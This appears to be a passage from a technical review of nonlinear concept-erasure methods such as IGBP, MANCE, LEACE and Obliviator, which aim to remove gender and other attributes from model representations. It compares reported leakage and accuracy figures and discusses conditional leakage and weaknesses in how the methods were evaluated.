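Iskander and colleagues justify the measure by its high correlation with bias in classifiers, citing Orgad, Goldfarb-Tarrant and Belinkov's *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). That study found a high correlation for coreference resolution, which means working out which words refer to the same person. The correlation was lower for occupation prediction, the task used here, but it rose when Orgad and colleagues retrained the final classification layer.

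### Probe size and number of rounds

To see how much the nonlinear probe contributes, Iskander and colleagues ran 50 rounds of IGBP with each of six probes. One was linear, which makes IGBP equivalent to INLP. The others had one, two or three hidden layers as wide as the input, or a single hidden layer two or three times as wide. On the biographies, the gap was noticeably smaller with any of the nonlinear probes than with the linear one. Larger networks reduced it slightly further, but not significantly, and lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points. The results on the tweets were similar, with accuracy falling by at most 1.32 points. One hidden layer was therefore enough for these tasks, at least as measured by the gap. The comparison did not measure leakage, so a larger probe might still have hidden more of the attribute from other nonlinear classifiers.

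The number of rounds matters more. The fairness gap fell quickly in the early rounds and then levelled off, while accuracy kept declining slowly. A full run took half an hour to an hour on the tweets and one to three hours on the biographies, using a single consumer graphics card.

### How fair the comparison was

For the leakage test, Iskander and colleagues chose a deeper network than IGBP's own probes, partly to have a stronger adversary. But they used a single ReLU network with fixed settings, so its accuracy is only a lower limit on what an adversary could recover.

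The stopping rules were less favorable to the other methods than to IGBP. Iskander and colleagues stopped each of the other methods when the kind of leakage it targets had disappeared. For INLP and RLACE, that is linear leakage, so it is unsurprising that a nonlinear probe still succeeded. For IGBP, they chose a stopping threshold that gave good fairness and accuracy on the development data. They did not report a similar search for the other methods, and more rounds of INLP might have narrowed the gap further, probably with some loss of accuracy.

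Published results for linear methods on this dataset vary a lot. In *Null It Out*, INLP reduced the gap on frozen BERT from 18.4 to 9.5 points, about as low as IGBP's 9.9, but accuracy fell by more than five points. Ravfogel and colleagues trained each gender classifier within one occupation in that experiment, which may explain part of the difference. *LEACE* reports that its own method reduced the gap from 19.8 to 8.4, whereas *Preserving Task-Relevant Information Under Linear Concept Removal* (2025) found that LEACE reduced it by only one or two points. IGBP's advantage in reducing the gap is therefore less certain than its advantage in reducing nonlinear leakage.

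Iskander and colleagues predicted occupations with logistic regression, which is linear. For sentiment they used an SVM but did not name its kernel, so that model may not be linear. A linear model cannot compute a product of its inputs such as x₁x₂, the feature that separated the eight points in the first section. The biography experiments therefore do not show how much IGBP would help when a nonlinear classifier uses the vectors, which is when removing nonlinear information should matter most.

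Both attributes were binary, and the labels were approximate. Gender labels in the biographies came from pronouns, and race labels in the tweets came from a model's predictions of dialect. In the earlier INLP experiments on tweets, the gap before erasure ranged from 19 to 45 points, depending on how strongly dialect and sentiment were correlated in the training data. Iskander and colleagues do not state the correlation they used, so their starting gap of 30.2 points is hard to compare with other results.

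The paper acknowledges that IGBP slows inference, depends on its probes, and may work poorly with small datasets or data that contain little information about the attribute. Someone could also increase bias by reversing the direction of the steps. IGBP does not guarantee any fairness criterion, such as demographic parity, which requires a classifier to give each prediction equally often to every group. The smallest gap it achieved, on the tweets, was still 9.2 points.

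## How much of the attribute remains, and why

The 2023 experiments covered small models and did not include LEACE. In July 2026, Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar published a larger comparison in *MANCE*. On text, IGBP left less of the attribute than LEACE or INLP, but rarely removed all of it. On images, IGBP did no better than INLP.

### IGBP on newer models

Avitan and colleagues took representations from the middle layer of 13 language models with 0.5 to 27 billion parameters. They erased three attributes separately from each model's representations: the gender of a biography's subject, whether a response is safe, and sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with the user). Each of the resulting 39 settings had its own control task, such as predicting the subject's occupation when gender was erased. They also erased 40 attributes of celebrity faces, such as smiling or wearing glasses, from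 representations of CelebA images. The control tasks there were to predict either the five other facial attributes most correlated with the erased one or the five least correlated.

An eraser that works in rounds gives a different result after each round. Avitan and colleagues therefore limited how much accuracy a method could lose on the control task, and reported the round within that limit whose leakage was closest to the majority baseline. The table shows the text results for the strictest limit, one percentage point. A setting counts as "at baseline" if a new probe scores within 0.5 points of the baseline. The totals differ because some methods could not stay within the limit in every setting.

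| Method | Mean leakage above baseline (points) | Settings at baseline |
|---|---|---|
| LEACE | 18.3 | 5 of 38 |
| INLP | 14.1 | 7 of 38 |
| IGBP | 9.5 | 4 of 37 |
| Obliviator | 4.3 | 13 of 39 |
| MANCE++ | 1.6 | 19 of 33 |

IGBP left roughly half as much leakage as LEACE, but it reached the baseline in only four settings. All four were for sycophancy, which INLP also removed almost completely from most models. Loosening the limit to allow a loss of ten points of control accuracy hardly helped, as IGBP's mean leakage was still 9.4 points.

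Under the one-point limit, a second table in the same study gives IGBP's mean leakage as 11.5 points instead of 9.5, and Avitan and colleagues do not explain the difference. The second table averages absolute values, while in the first, results below the baseline offset those above it, but this changes IGBP's mean by well under half a point. The second table also covers 38 settings instead of 37, but one extra setting could raise the mean that much only if its leakage were about 85 points above the baseline, which is impossible when the baseline is over 50%. The two tables probably come from different runs, so IGBP's true average is uncertain by about two points.

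The averages also hide a large difference between model families:

| Models | INLP (points above baseline) | IGBP (points above baseline) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Mistral | 20.0 | 4.7 |
| Qwen | 13.1 | 4.7 |
| Gemma | about 12 | about 14 |

IGBP removed far more of the attribute than INLP on Llama, Mistral and Qwen, but slightly less on Gemma. On the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3, a probe predicting safety still beat the baseline by 26.1 points after IGBP. The study does not explain this difference. Small probes may train poorly on Gemma's vectors. LEACE does not remove nonlinear information, yet after LEACE the gender probe did no better than the baseline on the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3, though it reached 88.9% accuracy on a Llama model. If IGBP's own probes had similar trouble, their gradients would have been poor guides to where gender was encoded.

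On images, IGBP left 5.8 points with the least correlated controls and 7.0 with the most correlated, compared with 5.5 and 5.8 for INLP. IGBP did better on some easily visible attributes. With the least correlated controls, it left 16.0 points for smiling, compared with INLP's 22.3, but it did worse on eyeglasses, leaving 6.0 points while INLP left zero. Gender remained easy to predict after either method, at 33.7 points above the baseline for IGBP and 36.3 for INLP. Each eraser had only 1,200 training images, and some attributes are rare. He et al., who also used CelebA, dropped six of the 40 attributes because fewer than 5% of the faces had them. A probe may predict the majority answer for such attributes, so a score of zero is weak evidence of erasure.

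Avitan and colleagues developed MANCE, the method that performed best, and ran every comparison themselves. They measured leakage with a single small probe of 128 hidden units, much smaller than the one used in 2023, so a stronger probe might recover more of the attribute after any of these methods. They also chose each method's best round using the same test examples they used to report leakage, which makes every method that works in rounds look somewhat better than it would on new data.

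### Why probes still succeed

Each IGBP step defeats only one probe, and the deeper network that Iskander and colleagues used to measure leakage could still recover gender after the last step. MANCE, another method guided by probes, removed most of the remaining leakage when Avitan and colleagues ran it on the output of IGBP, reducing the mean from 11.5 to 1.6 points under the one-point limit. MANCE also follows the gradient of a neural probe, but it trains a new probe only every eighth round, so its 60 rounds use eight probes, whereas IGBP trains a new one for every step. The number of probes is therefore unlikely to explain MANCE's advantage.

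Taking several small steps with the same probe may matter more, because later steps can correct earlier ones that missed the decision boundary. IGBP's formula implies that its single step can miss, but neither study tests whether this causes leakage. A simple test would be to feed the moved vectors back to the same probe and count how many still have a logit far from zero.

Avitan and colleagues favour a different explanation. They assume that the vectors a model produces from ordinary text or images lie near a curved surface, or manifold, with far fewer dimensions than the full space. A probe's gradient can point away from this surface, and following it may damage other information. MANCE therefore finds the original vectors nearest to the current one and works out the main directions in which they vary. It keeps only the part of the gradient that lies along those directions, giving most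 weight to the directions with the most variation. With û as the resulting direction, scaled to length 1, the update is

x ← x − λ(xᵀû)û

MANCE chooses λ separately for each vector so that no step is longer than a tenth of the average distance to the neighbours. The search for neighbours makes it slow. In the benchmark where IGBP took about 20 seconds, MANCE took 459 seconds and LEACE took 4.

An ablation tested the explanation by removing the manifold constraint from MANCE++, a variant that first applies LEACE and then deletes the two directions in which the classes' variances differ most. When control accuracy could fall by at most five points, the unconstrained version left 10.0 points of leakage and the full version left none. The unconstrained version met the one-point limit in only 20 settings, compared with 33 for the full version.

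This test changed two things at once, because the unconstrained version also had no cap on step length. It used λ = 29.31 for every vector, the average value in MANCE++. In the formula above, λ = 1 removes the whole component along û. If a vector's component is 2 and its neighbours are 10 away on average, MANCE moves it by at most 1, so λ is 0.5. With λ = 29.31, the component would go from 2 to −56.6. The test may therefore show mainly that huge steps are harmful. It also does not test IGBP, whose steps are only as long as its linear approximation requires. The manifold explanation is plausible for IGBP, but the evidence for it is indirect.

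### What occupation alone reveals

Some leakage would remain even if an eraser removed every direct sign of gender, because occupation correlates with gender. An attacker could predict a person's occupation from the erased vector and then guess the more common gender in that occupation.

A fairness measure in Saillenfest and Lemberger's experiments gives a rough idea of how well this would work. They trained an occupation classifier on unerased BERT vectors from Bias in Bios. For each of the 28 occupations, they took the difference between the share of women and the share of men whom the classifier assigned to it. The absolute differences add up to 0.57. The sum would be 0 if women and men had the same distribution of predicted occupations, and 2 if they had none in common. With equal numbers of women and men, the best guess from predicted occupation alone is right with probability

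½ + 0.57/4 ≈ 0.64

Occupation alone could thus account for about two thirds of the gap between the majority baseline of 53.5% and the 69.7% accuracy that a probe reached after IGBP in 2023. The probe may not have relied on occupation, however, and the estimate assumes that IGBP left the predicted occupations mostly unchanged. That assumption is reasonable because occupation accuracy fell by only about one percentage point.

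An eraser can still go below 64%, but only by changing which occupations a classifier predicts. To give women and men the same distribution of predicted occupations, it would have to change at least 14% of the predictions (0.57/4). Accuracy could fall by less than that, because some of the changes may correct errors.

Claims of erasure "to chance" therefore need checking when the eraser also keeps occupation accuracy high. MANCE++ reduced gender leakage to the baseline on 12 of 13 models while losing at most five points of occupation accuracy. If the biographies in that study had a similar gender imbalance, either the method changed many occupation predictions without making them much less accurate, or the small probe missed a gender signal that an attacker could recover through occupation. One could find out by predicting occupations from the erased vectors and guessing gender from those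 predictions.

### Leakage among people with the same occupation

Leakage at the baseline may not be the right goal. He et al. distinguish what the task label already reveals about the attribute from what the vectors add, which they call conditional leakage. For biographies, conditional leakage is whatever the vectors reveal about gender among people with the same occupation.

They prove that if the task and the attribute are associated, vectors that are fully independent of the attribute must have conditional leakage, unless they carry no information about the task. Take 100 women, of whom 80 are nurses and 20 are surgeons, and 100 men with the reverse proportions. Suppose an eraser moves everyone to one of two locations, A or B:

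| Location | Women, nurses | Men, nurses | Women, surgeons | Men, surgeons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 20 | 0 | 30 |
| B | 30 | 0 | 20 | 50 |

Each location has 50 women and 50 men, so location alone gives no information about gender. It still helps predict occupation, because 70% of the people at A are nurses and 70% of those at B are surgeons. But anyone who knows that a person at B is a nurse also knows that she is a woman.

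No other arrangement of the vectors avoids the problem. Suppose gender can't be predicted from location among nurses or among surgeons. The women's locations would then be a mixture of 80% nurses' and 20% surgeons' locations, and the men's would be the reverse. These mixtures are equal only if nurses and surgeons have the same distribution of locations, in which case the vectors contain no information about occupation.

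An ordinary leakage test can miss this, as the chest X-rays from the first section show. The task there was to detect collapsed lungs, and the attribute to hide was the presence of a chest tube. A lung had collapsed in 88% of the images with a tube and 11% of those without. He and colleagues measured leakage by AUROC, the probability that an attacker's score ranks a random image with a tube above a random image without one. The diagnosis alone gives 0.886. After LEACE, an attacker with only the vectors reached 0.804, so the vectors seemed to reveal nothing beyond the diagnosis. But when the attacker also knew the diagnosis and compared only patients who shared it, the score was 0.771, above the 0.5 that guessing gives.

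He and colleagues then changed LEACE to make the class means equal within each diagnosis instead of overall. Conditional leakage barely changed, at 0.767, but a linear classifier detected collapsed lungs much better than after ordinary LEACE. Its AUROC was 0.907 before erasure, 0.731 after ordinary LEACE and 0.865 after the new version. They tested only linear erasers, but their proof covers any method, including IGBP if it reached full independence. For a recruiter who only wants to hide what a biography reveals about gender beyond the occupation, no conditional leakage is a better target than 53.5% probe accuracy. A probe should then reach about 64% overall.

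A probe can also score at or below the baseline when the attribute is still recoverable. Johansson (2024), in *What Happens to a Dataset Transformed by a Projection-based Concept Removal Method?*, studied linear projections fitted to a whole dataset. He first considered projecting out the difference between the class means, which makes the two means identical. Holding out one example then moves the mean of the rest of its class away from it. For instance, suppose that after the projection one class consists of the values 0, 2 and 4, so both classes have a mean of 2. Without the 4, the first class has a mean of 1, so a classifier that picks the class with the nearest mean assigns the 4 to the wrong class. Johansson proves that this classifier can never confidently place a held-out example in its own class.

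INLP had a similar effect on BERT vectors of product reviews. After enough rounds, classifiers trained on part of the data predicted the removed label for the rest with less than 50% accuracy. Examples tended to lie near examples of the opposite class, so an algorithm that grouped dissimilar examples together could often reconstruct the original labels perfectly. The reconstruction worked best when the vectors had many more dimensions than there were examples, and it could even work when the labels were random, because the projection had added information about them to the data.

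Johansson did not test IGBP. The problem does not arise if one fits the eraser on separate data, and the leakage figures for IGBP come from held-out examples. But a hospital that fits an eraser to its patients' vectors and then releases those same vectors could have this problem even if the probe score is low.

### Methods that aim for independence

Several newer methods replace probes with a measure of how much the vectors depend on the attribute, and train an eraser to reduce that dependence.

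Obliviator, by Akbari and colleagues, uses the Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC), which measures how strongly functions of the vector can correlate with functions of the attribute. With a suitable kernel, HSIC is zero only if the vector and the attribute are independent. Each round trains a network to lower HSIC between its output and the attribute while keeping it high between the output and the original vectors. If task labels are available, the network is also trained to preserve the dependence between its output and those labels. Independence is guaranteed only if HSIC is zero over the whole population, whereas training lowers an estimate from a sample.

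LEOPARD, by Saillenfest and Lemberger, looks for a linear projection that makes the distributions of the two groups match. It measures the mismatch by comparing the average similarity between vectors in the same group with the average similarity between vectors in different groups. With a Gaussian kernel, an exact match would again imply independence, but there may be no projection that achieves this and keeps enough useful information. The user chooses how many dimensions to keep.

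In *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026) train an autoencoder, a pair of networks that compress a vector and then reconstruct it. The reconstructing network also receives the person's gender as a separate input, so the compressed vector need not contain it. Training penalises reconstruction errors and dependence between the compressed vector and gender, as measured by HSIC. They prove that if reconstruction is perfect and the compressed vector is independent of gender, the compressed vector keeps all the other information in the original.

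None of these three papers includes IGBP in its main comparisons. The table compares their results with IGBP's 2023 results for gender in frozen BERT vectors from Bias in Bios. The Obliviator figures come from Simai and colleagues. The studies used different data splits and probes, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Gender leakage (%) | Occupation accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| IGBP | 69.7 | 78.8 |
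| LEOPARD, 150 dimensions | 55.9 | 65.5 |
| Obliviator, without occupation labels | about 56 | about 56 |
| Obliviator, with occupation labels | about 56 | about 61 |
| Conditional autoencoder | about 56 | about 74 |

IGBP keeps the most occupation accuracy but leaves by far the most gender information, partly because its stopping rule protects the main task. The autoencoder loses about five more points of accuracy but brings the remaining gender information much closer to the baseline.

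Avitan and colleagues compared IGBP with Obliviator and found that Obliviator left less information on average across attributes, but IGBP left less about gender. This held on all six Llama, Mistral and Qwen models when control accuracy could fall by at most five points. On the larger Llama model, IGBP left 2.1 points and Obliviator 15.8. Akbari and colleagues had reported that Obliviator erased gender almost completely, but they let it run until leakage approached the baseline, however much accuracy fell.

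The autoencoder's guarantee also assumes that everything else in the vector is independent of gender. Simai and colleagues acknowledge that this is an idealisation. It fails for biographies because some occupations have far more women than others. The proof by He and colleagues means that even if the compressed vectors were independent of gender, anyone who knew a person's occupation could still learn something about their gender.
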